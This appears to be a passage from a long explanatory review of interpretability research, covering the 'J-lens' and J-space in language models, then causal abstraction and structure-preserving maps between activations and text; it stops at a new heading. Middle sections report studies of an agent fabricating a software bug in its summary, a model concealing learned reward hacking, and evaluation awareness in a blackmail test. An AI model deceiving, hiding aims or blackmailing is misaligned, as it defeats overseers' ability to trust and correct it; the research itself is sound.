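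| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row controls for the possibility that changing the remainder causes later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space, which then produces the answer. To block this route, the experimenters recorded the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors in a run without any intervention and held them at those values during the swap. Swapping the remainder then had almost no effect.

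The two columns are not equally strong evidence. In the naming test, the experimenters scaled all the changes to the same size. Without this scaling, a part with 6 to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test measures each direction's effect per unit of length, which may differ from its contribution in an ordinary run. The clamp is also weaker evidence for naming. Near the end of the network, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the row of the unembedding that produces the word, so holding it fixed there would stop the model from writing "rugby" whichever route the concept had taken.

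That objection doesn't apply to the reasoning test, because the clamped concept is the unspoken step and the model can still write any answer. The fall from 28% to 6% is therefore the better evidence that this kind of silent reasoning goes through the J-space.

In a forum comment, Viswanath reports a similar result from splitting concept vectors in the same way and injecting each half into Llama-70B, an open model. The model denied every injection of the non-J-space half, although that half still had causal effects.

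### Holding a concept in mind

The J-space also responds to instructions. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" deeper in the model.

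Much of this effect comes from simply mentioning the concept. In the tests with categories and sums, the concept appeared in the lens nearly as often when it was only mentioned as when the model was asked to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as only mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task made it appear less often.

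Another experiment tested whether instructions of this kind alter everything the model represents about a text. The model read JavaScript code and was told to imagine the code was Python. The lens score for the word "python" rose, but the output of a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely changed, although it changed strongly for real Python code. The instruction seems to have changed what the model could say about the code more than how it processed the code.

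### Used but not named

If the J-space holds what a model can report and reason with, it should lack much of the information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by putting different questions before the same passage.

A model can use a grammatical property without the property's name appearing in the lens. In one case, the model was asked for the next word of a passage that led up to an adjective. It wrote "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The same happened with tense. The model continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the model was asked when the events took place.

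The same is true of line length. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where it broke them. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

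A word can also appear in the lens when the current task doesn't depend on it. For passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" made the model identify the passage as French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But with the same replacement, the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

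Asking a model about its own workings can bring a property into the J-space, so an accurate answer doesn't show that the model could have named the property while it was doing the original task. The model may also have used a property that it doesn't mention.

To test what depends on the J-space in general, the experimenters removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Even under the heaviest version of this removal, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and find answers in a text. Its performance fell to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step, and it became much worse at translation, summaries and sonnets. Its performance on grade-school maths problems fell less when it could write out its working.

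Under a milder version of the same treatment, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but its tone became flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of how another person felt became flat in the same way, so the result gives little reason to think that the J-space holds experiences of the model's own.

Gurnee and colleagues have no rule for predicting whether a new task will need the J-space. In one test, the prompt alluded to France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. The model could still name France after the vector for France was removed in the earlier middle layers, but when the task was to name a different country, it wrongly answered France about five times as often as before.

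### What training adds

Training a language model to predict text produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. The J-space already exists in the base model, and the later training seems to add the assistant's point of view. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the trained assistant while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the base model.

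Some of these reactions never appear in the output. For choices on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, the experimenters started its answer with the option it preferred less. "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

If a model's silent reasoning uses things it could say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They cut off transcripts of Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, added a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and had the model write a reply based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. They then trained the model to produce these replies without seeing the principles, but never trained it on better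 behaviour in the tasks.

Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. In one benchmark of 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write a progress summary. After training, the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22 but made no difference to the untrained model. On a second benchmark, where the instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors raised it to 0.23. The removal also made the untrained model worse on this benchmark, so the result is harder to interpret.

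Nanda liked the method but thought it was weak evidence for the theory, since other accounts of how language models work could have suggested the same experiment. The removal on the first benchmark is more specific, because it links most of the improvement to particular words that the model didn't have to write.

### Looking for what a model leaves out

Because the J-lens can show contents that never reach the output, researchers hope to use it to check models for hidden aims and suspicions. One model had learned to please its automated graders in training by exploiting their biases, and had been trained to conceal this. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in this model even on a simple multiplication question. It never showed them in a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word.

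In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. The model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the experimenters removed the vectors for such words, the model wrote that the situation was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda cautions that removing the vectors may just keep the model from writing "test" in its reasoning, and that the missing word could then affect everything that follows.

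It remains unclear how reliably the lens detects such suspicions. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from the words "fictional" and "simulation" and compared it with the results of a verbaliser-based method. A random position flagged by that method had a higher score than a random unflagged one 85% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the method may itself be wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead checked whether the model went on to produce a marker of evaluation awareness. On the same kind of pairwise comparison, Anthropic's readout reached a median of only 53% across four benchmarks. A longer word list reached 72%, which suggests that detection depends heavily on knowing which words to look for.

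### Other models, other lenses

The experiments above used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated several of them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages to compute the average. They also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens at the end of ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. This preliminary result suggests that the lens may sometimes reveal a step the model is about to carry out as well as the concepts it is working with. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has an interactive version of the lens for open models that includes the spider question.

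*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared J-lens directions with other directions in several open models. In every model, J-lens directions had more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions did. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, came closer to the J-lens in effect size than random directions did, and in Qwen3-14B they matched it after the first five.

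The J-lens did badly on much smaller and older models. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it did better at the remaining layer by a single rank. More data and several other adjustments didn't help. This counts against the J-lens being a better logit lens for any transformer. It is weaker evidence about the J-space in large models, because Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have one, and because a lens can be poor at predicting the next token and still be good at finding unspoken steps, as the J-lens was in Sonnet 4.5.

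The estimation method may also change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the J++-lens, a successor by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that still uses one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The title of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work without awareness, and a content becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. The workspace holds little at a time, and contents enter it abruptly.

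Some of this has a parallel in the J-space, which holds few contents and which many parts of the network read from and write to. To test whether contents enter it abruptly, the experimenters gave the model an artificial blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other.

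In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information in one direction until it writes a token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. They remain very uncertain whether such models have any experience, and have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace.

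### Single words without grammar

The most serious limit of the J-lens is its vocabulary. The lens has one direction per token, and many concepts have no token of their own. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to combine. Some readouts make no sense, and nobody knows whether they are noise or concepts without a name.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens averages activations from passages written so that a given word would come next, then subtracts the average for other words and corrects for how activations normally vary. It reads "blackmail" directly. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary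 beforehand. The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose whole phrases, and on the blackmail transcript it produced "personal leverage over him". In Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations, after the activations were rescaled to even out variation across directions.

Even a readout with a word for every concept wouldn't show how the concepts fit together. If it listed "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model could be representing the claim that spiders have eight legs, or the question of whether they do. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model's concepts have roles and relations that a list of words can't show.

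## What it means for the mapping to preserve structure

A readout that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the three are related. A full sentence could state the relation, but checking whether it does so correctly requires an exact definition of what the words should preserve. Mathematics has several such definitions, some much stricter than others.

### Six definitions

Let $e$ be an expression map that takes each internal state $h$ to a text $e(h)$. Let $f$ be an operation on states, such as adding a steering vector, and $g$ an operation on texts, such as replacing a word.

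| Kind of map | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Injective | $e(h) = e(h')$ only if $h = h'$ | Different states get different texts |
| Order-preserving | if $h \leq h'$, then $e(h) \leq e(h')$ | A higher state never gets a lower text |
| Similarity-preserving | $d(e(h), e(h')) \approx c \cdot d(h, h')$ | Texts differ in proportion to how much the states differ |
| Homomorphism | $e(f(h)) = g(e(h))$ | Changing the state and then expressing it gives the same text as expressing it and then changing the text |
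| Functor | $F(b \circ a) = F(b) \circ F(a)$ | Every change of state has a matching change of text, and chains of changes match too |
| Natural transformation | $\alpha_Y \circ F(a) = G(a) \circ \alpha_X$ | One translation holds good across a whole system of changes |

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a map can have a later property and lack an earlier one. Injectivity, for example, is hard to achieve with a short text. In the lazy dog experiment, the 10,000 distinct states all led to the same next word.

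Checking whether the mapping preserves order or similarity involves comparing states, which requires choosing a ranking or a distance for both the internal representations and the words. For a homomorphism, the comparison is between changes in state. Mathematicians draw this comparison as a square with two routes between opposite corners, and say that the square commutes if both routes give the same result.

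Functors and natural transformations come from category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. Two arrows combine into one when the first ends where the second begins, and each object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving combinations and identity arrows. Suppose $a$ replaces soccer with rugby in an activation and $b$ replaces rugby with tennis. A functor assigns a text edit to each, and its edit for $a$ followed by $b$ must equal the edit for $a$ followed by the edit for $b$.

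Functors let people study something difficult through something easier. In Quanta Magazine's *Where Does Meaning Live in a Sentence?* (2025), the mathematician Tai-Danae Bradley gives the example of translating two complicated spaces into vector spaces. If the vector spaces have different dimensions, the original spaces can't be the same. People who read an agent's text to learn about its activations hope to make this kind of inference.

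### Cold, warm, hot

Suppose a toy model has three states, 1, 2 and 4, which it expresses as "cold", "warm" and "hot". The function $f$ doubles 1 and 2 and leaves 4 unchanged, while $g$ changes "cold" to "warm" and "warm" to "hot" and leaves "hot" unchanged.

Doubling state 1 gives 2, which the model expresses as "warm". Expressing state 1 first gives "cold", and the next warmer word is again "warm". The two routes also agree for the other states, so the map is a homomorphism. It is injective and preserves order, but it doesn't preserve distances, because states 2 and 4 are twice as far apart as 1 and 2, while their words are one step apart in both cases.

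Now swap two labels, so that state 2 becomes "hot" and state 4 becomes "warm", but keep the same operation on words.

| State | Original labels: double, then express | Original labels: express, then go warmer | Swapped labels: double, then express | Swapped labels: express, then go warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm | warm | hot | warm |
| 2 | hot | hot | warm | hot |
| 4 | hot | hot | warm | hot |

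With the swapped labels the square fails for every state. An experimenter can repair it by relabelling the word operation as well, so that it turns "cold" into "hot", turns "hot" into "warm", and leaves "warm" alone. The repair works for any relabelling $\pi$. If $e' = \pi \circ e$ and $g' = \pi \circ g \circ \pi^{-1}$, then

$$e'(f(h)) = \pi(g(e(h))) = g'(e'(h))$$

The relabelled map preserves doubling just as well as the original did, but it misleads ordinary readers, who see "hot" and think the model is in its highest state when it is in the middle one.

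A mapping can therefore preserve structure and still produce false descriptions. Truth also depends on what the state represents, $c(h)$, and on what an ordinary reader takes the text to mean, $m(t)$. A description is faithful only if $m(e(h)) = c(h)$, which the square does not guarantee. The same relabelling argument applies to natural language autoencoders, where a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

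Even without any relabelling, an experimenter who chooses $g$ after the experiment can always make the square commute if $e$ is injective. Setting $g = e \circ f \circ e^{-1}$ achieves this, since this operation recovers the state from the text, applies $f$ to it and puts the result into words. The test is therefore informative only if $g$ is fixed beforehand, for example by what the words ordinarily mean.

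### Which details a text can leave out

A map can lose information and still be a homomorphism. Suppose a model uses "cold" for state 1 and "not cold" for states 2 and 4. Doubling the state always leads to "not cold", so the current word is enough to determine the next one. If the model instead uses "mild" for 1 and 2 and "hot" for 4, the current word is not enough, because doubling takes state 1 from "mild" to "mild" but state 2 from "mild" to "hot".

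Preserving structure matters for an agent that keeps notes between runs. Each step changes the state of the task, and the agent updates its notes. If two states lead to the same note but require different next steps, a later run that receives only the note can't choose correctly in both cases. The note can omit any detail that doesn't affect what comes next.

Category theory has a version of the square for systems that keep running. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, uses the standard term coalgebra for a set of states and a rule that takes each state to what follows it. A homomorphism between two coalgebras is a map between their states that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a step. For an agent, this would require its notes to change in step with the internal states they stand for.

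### When words are drawn at random

A model usually samples its words, so the same state may give "warm" on one run and "hot" on the next. The expression map then has to take each state to a probability distribution over texts. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines language models in this way, as functions from a prompt to a distribution over possible outputs. The square becomes an equation between distributions:

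$$\sum_t g(t' \mid t)\, e(t \mid h) = e(t' \mid f(h))$$

The left side expresses the state and then changes the text, and the right side changes the state and then expresses it. Suppose state 1 gives "cold" with probability 0.9 and "warm" with probability 0.1. Moving each word one step up in temperature predicts that state 2 will give "warm" with probability 0.9 and "hot" with probability 0.1. If the actual probabilities for state 2 are 0.8 and 0.2, the two sides differ by 0.1, the amount of probability on the wrong word.

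No trained network will make such squares commute exactly, but researchers can measure the gap between the results of a square's two paths. An approximate naturality score divides the average gap by the average gap after randomly re-pairing the items on the two sides. A score of 0 means the square commutes, and 1 means the original pairing does no better than a random one. If random pairings give an average gap of 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 scores 0.2. The score applies only to the operations and distance measure the researchers chose, so a map may do well for one kind of change and badly for another.

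A Markov category is a framework for combining random maps like these. In it, maps can run one after another or side by side, and values can be copied or discarded. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) builds on such categories.

A map is deterministic if copying its input before applying it always gives the same result as applying it once and copying the output. Sampling a word from a state need not be deterministic. When an agent writes one note and two later runs read it, the word is copied after sampling, so both runs get the same word. When someone asks the model the same question twice, the state is copied before sampling, so the answers can differ. With the probabilities for state 1, they agree only 82% of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

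### Meanings, texts and the missing map

The best-known homomorphism in the study of language goes from expressions to meanings. The logician Richard Montague set it out in 1970, and Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, writes it in this form, apart from the letters:

$$m(F_\gamma(t_1, \ldots, t_k)) = G_\gamma(m(t_1), \ldots, m(t_k))$$

Each grammatical rule $\gamma$ consists of two operations. $F_\gamma$ joins expressions into a longer one, and $G_\gamma$ computes the longer expression's meaning from the meanings of its parts. In "both true and it is not the case that false", "true" means 1 and "false" means 0. Negation turns the 0 into 1, and "both … and" combines the two 1s to give 1.

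An agent's expression map would need a similar property, but from states to texts. If a network builds the state for "the test passed and the file is missing" from the states for the two claims, the text for the whole should combine the texts for the two claims in a matching way. Researchers would first have to find out how the network combines claims. A ranked list of words can't meet this standard because it has no rule for joining the words.

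Wei also cites, as a warning, Zadrozny's 1994 proof that for any language and any assignment of meanings, one can construct a semantics that satisfies the principle that the parts determine the whole. The principle has content only once the operations on each side are specified, and the same point applies to the freely chosen $g$.

In 2021, Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos published another construction, which involves only texts. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) summarises it. The objects are pieces of text, and a single number, $\pi(y \mid x)$, replaces the set of arrows from $x$ to $y$. This number is the probability that the model continues $x$ into $y$. Using numbers in this way makes the construction an enriched category. The probabilities multiply, by the chain rule. If "the quick" becomes "the quick brown" with probability 0.8, and that becomes "the quick brown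 fox" with probability 0.9, then "the quick" becomes "the quick brown fox" with probability 0.72.

In this construction, the meaning of a text is the collection of probabilities for everything that may follow it. *An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (Bradley, 2024) describes this as a move from texts and their statistics to a space closer to meaning. The construction doesn't include activations, but the distribution a model computes from its final vector gives the probabilities of one-token continuations.

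No published framework appears to model the map from an agent's internal states to its utterances directly as a functor or a homomorphism. Tanner comes close, conjecturing that an agent with a fixed identity is a functor from contexts to distributions over responses. However, this mapping starts from contexts rather than internal states, and Tanner hasn't verified that it satisfies the composition law. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) proposes a functor between unconscious and conscious memory but doesn't extend it to speech. Wang's categories cover transformers, agents and the organisation of their work.

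*Functorial Language Models* (2021) does go from vectors to words. It uses a functor to turn grammatical structure into vector meanings, then applies a softmax to get a distribution over words. The softmax isn't linear, so this last step falls outside the category of vector spaces used for the rest. Applying any of these frameworks to what an agent says about its states therefore extends them.

### Causal abstraction

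Causal abstraction, a framework from the study of causes, fits this purpose best. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define when a physical system carries out a given computation.

A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each, which computes its value from other variables. Take a detailed model $L$, such as a neural network, and a simpler model $H$, such as a short algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate the values of the variables in $L$ into values for $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

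$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same values as if we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. In the sport example, the intervention $i$ would replace soccer with rugby in the activation, and $\omega(i)$ would set the variable "chosen sport" to rugby.

Constructive abstraction is a special case in which every variable of the algorithm has its own group of variables in the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task involving two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results.

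In the hand-built network, two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ from the left pair. These values are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so the variable "left pair matches" corresponds to whether the two units have equal values. Two other units do the same for the right pair. Another layer of four units has no counterpart in the algorithm, and the abstraction ignores it.

An interchange intervention tests such a match. Suppose both pairs match in one input, and only the right pair matches in another. The experimenter runs the network on the second input, takes the values of the two left-hand units, and puts them into the network's run on the first input. Given the same replacement, the algorithm answers no, and the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. This procedure is a form of patching.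 The swap of "spider" for "ant" tested one such square.

A text description of an agent could serve as the simpler model. For example, a description might say that the agent thinks a test has failed and will therefore rerun it. If we change "failed" to "passed" in the description and make the matching change to the agent's activations, the edited description should yield a correct prediction of what the agent does. This is a stricter requirement than matching the agent's next action, which a good guess based on the transcript could also do.

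Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier experiments on a network trained for the pairs task found no direct constructive abstraction. A match appeared only after the experimenters rotated the space of activations, so that the variables lay along new axes. They build this into their definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted translation of its variables. Whether a system implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which translations are permitted.

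### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Category theory can state the same requirement more compactly. In the cold–warm–hot example, the abstract instruction "get warmer" means doubling for numbers and moving to the next warmer word for words. Each of these realisations is a functor from the abstract scheme, and the expression map is a natural transformation from the numerical functor to the verbal one.

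Englberger and Dhami treat causal models in this way. The abstract scheme is a diagram of which variables affect which, and a functor fills in each mechanism with probabilities. A simpler model is an abstraction of a detailed one if there is a natural transformation $\tau$ with deterministic components, so that for every variable $A$ with causes $\mathrm{pa}(A)$,

$$\tau_A \circ p_L(A \mid \mathrm{pa}(A)) = p_H(A \mid \mathrm{pa}(A)) \circ \tau_{\mathrm{pa}(A)}$$

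Running the detailed mechanism and translating its result gives the same distribution as translating its inputs and running the simple mechanism. Because $\tau$ must be deterministic, a verbaliser that samples its descriptions wouldn't qualify, though one that always chose the most probable word could. Abstractions of this kind also compose, so if a text is an abstraction of a network and a summary is an abstraction of the text, the summary is an abstraction of the network.

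Englberger and Dhami also define a version in which the mapping runs in the opposite direction. Their main definition groups detailed states that have the same effects on later variables, while the reversed one groups states that earlier variables affect in the same way. Two states of an agent might lead to the same next action but have different causes. A description that groups them could help predict what the agent will do without explaining well how it reached its current state.

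Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, generalise the idea from mechanisms to queries. A query is a question that someone puts to a model, such as what output follows from a given input when a certain variable is held fixed. Writing $Q_L$ and $Q_H$ for matching queries at the two levels, they require

$$Q_H \circ \tau_X = \tau_Y \circ Q_L$$

Lorenz and Tull distinguish downward abstractions, which assign a detailed query to each simple one, from upward abstractions, which go from detailed queries to simple ones. They also define a stronger, component-level kind, in which each mechanism of the simple model corresponds to a piece of the detailed model that does the same job. They say that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction, after which it is a case of this stronger kind.

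An agent's written account of its work might give correct answers to every what-if question in a test even though the network took different steps. A component-level match would rule this out, because each written step would need a counterpart in the computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes a related view, treating faithfulness as a relation between the path of the internal states and the path of the written text.

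### Any network, any algorithm

If any translation is permitted, causal abstraction no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They consider interchange interventions, where every inserted value comes from a run on a real input.

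The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer gives different inputs different states, that each layer has, for every possible output, a state that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The second condition is the injectivity discussed earlier, which almost always holds for transformers if rounding is ignored.

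Because the network maps inputs to states injectively, each state identifies its input. An unrestricted translation can therefore recover the input from the state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value on its own axis. When the experimenter changes the value, the translation can return a state that produces the output the algorithm would give. The experimenter then finds the algorithm in the network because the translation supplied it.

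Sutter and colleagues showed that translations of this kind can be learned in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as translations and applied them to Pythia, a family of open language models. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task had a single inner variable for the order in which the names appeared. Untrained Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions, although they couldn't do the task.

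The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to show the ability to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer translation matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage before and after that step. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so their success did track what the model had learned.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm in the pairs task, which copied the first object, even the non-linear translations stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translations' limited capacity.

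The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Later philosophers answered that the mapping must also preserve causal and counterfactual relations. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter's theorem holds even with those requirements.

### Restricting the translation

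The most common remedy is to allow only linear translations, or only rotations, partly because later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear translation, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. This restriction could therefore miss real structure in some networks.

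Another option is to judge a match by its predictions. Geiger and colleagues accept that even an unrestricted match meets a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, but deny that every such match explains much. A child who has learned the general algorithm for comparing pairs should be able to apply it to arrows as well as to shapes and faces. A translation that fits only the inputs used to find it gives no reason to expect the algorithm to work on new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models behave on altered versions of a task.

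Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, restrict the explanation instead. They require that someone could rebuild each component of the network from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance:

$$d\big(f,\; R(I(f))\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $I$ gives the explanation of component $f$, and $R$ reconstructs the component from it. Among explanations that meet the tolerance, the shortest is best. The tolerance excludes uninformative explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component, and the preference for brevity counts against contrived ones. Neither condition ensures that the words in an explanation have their ordinary meanings.

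### Matches through spurious pathways

Linear translations can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear translation can match an algorithm by joining two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs but plays no part in the task, and the other changes the output.

One thought experiment uses a false rule of grammar, that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". It adds a neuron to a competent model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it feeds into nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. The experiment then defines a new axis halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes verbs plural.

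If both subjects are singular, a "man" sentence and a "woman" sentence differ by 2 on the neuron and have the same value on the verb direction. Patching the new axis from one sentence to the other moves the activation by 1 along both the neuron and the verb direction. Only the change on the verb direction has an effect, and it pushes the model towards "are". The false rule therefore appears to hold inside the model, although gender never affects its choice of verb.

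By the paper's theorem, an invertible linear map can always make a false rule pass the intervention test if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output strongly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments on Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made a false grammar rule pass the test.

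A more worrying case involved the carry in addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Changing the carry to zero should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Searches using rotations had found no carry variable in it, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one.

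The experimenters then removed the two dimensions it had found. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions, though it may still use them, since networks can sometimes compensate for what is missing. The direction that separated the inputs was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, unlike in a genuine case, subject–verb agreement in number.

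A description that names a variable must pass every swap test to be faithful, but it can pass them all and still be wrong about how the model works. The evidence is stronger if removing the variable also damages ordinary performance, as removing J-lens vectors did for questions with an unspoken step.

### Whether correspondence can give a state its content

All these tests check whether two structures match. Some philosophers hold that such a match is part of what makes an internal state represent something. On this view, a set of internal states can represent a set of things in the world if relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams (2025) examines this view in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

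Language models contain many structural correspondences. In one study that Williams describes, prompts that mentioned similar colours produced similar activations, and the pattern of similarities partly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. But a structural correspondence can't be enough to make one thing represent another, because such correspondences are so common that almost anything would then represent almost anything else.

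Williams argues that the system must also use the correspondence, in a way that explains how it succeeds at some task. The classic case is place cells in a rat's brain. Connections between these cells mirror distances between locations, and on several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses those connections to find a short path. A language model's activations may match the structure of text about colours, which in turn matches the structure of the colours themselves. To show that the model uses the match with the colours, researchers must rule out that it uses only the match with the text.

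Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, adds that a network needs operations that can use relations between its states. Attention is one such operation, since it compares vectors by taking their dot products. A transformer can therefore use similarity between states, though this doesn't show that it uses a particular correspondence.

A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it, but Geiger and colleagues find it difficult to say when a network has done so. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for comparing pairs on every input but one, where it treats two different objects as the same. This is a mistake relative to that algorithm, but not relative to a slightly more complicated one that includes the exception and so describes the network perfectly. Calling it a mistake therefore depends on preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

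The same choice affects whether a description of a state is false. Calling the middle state "hot" is an error only if that state represents moderate warmth, and the square linking doubling to the next warmer word doesn't determine what the state represents.

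## How much similarity, order and equivalence survive in words

Experiments have tested whether a model's words preserve similarity, order and equivalence among its internal states. The similarity tests mostly use single words. They check whether the model's answers treat two nouns as similar when the nouns have similar activations.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

Psychologists have long studied how people organise colours or musical notes by asking them to rate how similar the items are. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach with language models, whose similarity ratings for colours reproduce the colour wheel. Researchers can also record an open model's activations and check whether they agree with its ratings, whereas in studies of people they usually have only the ratings.

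Representational similarity analysis makes this check without matching up any coordinates. It computes how similar every pair of items is in one space, does the same in the other space, and correlates the two lists. Four words give six pairs. Here are some invented values:

| Pair | Similarity of activations | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| hammer, saw | 0.8 | 0.7 |
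| dog, hammer | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| dog, saw | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| cat, hammer | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| cat, saw | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect increasing linear relationship. These answers preserve most of the internal similarities.

A consistent mix-up can go unnoticed, as with the swapped temperature labels. If the model swapped its answers about dogs with those about hammers, and its answers about cats with those about saws, the correlation would rise slightly, to 0.97.

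### Five thousand nouns

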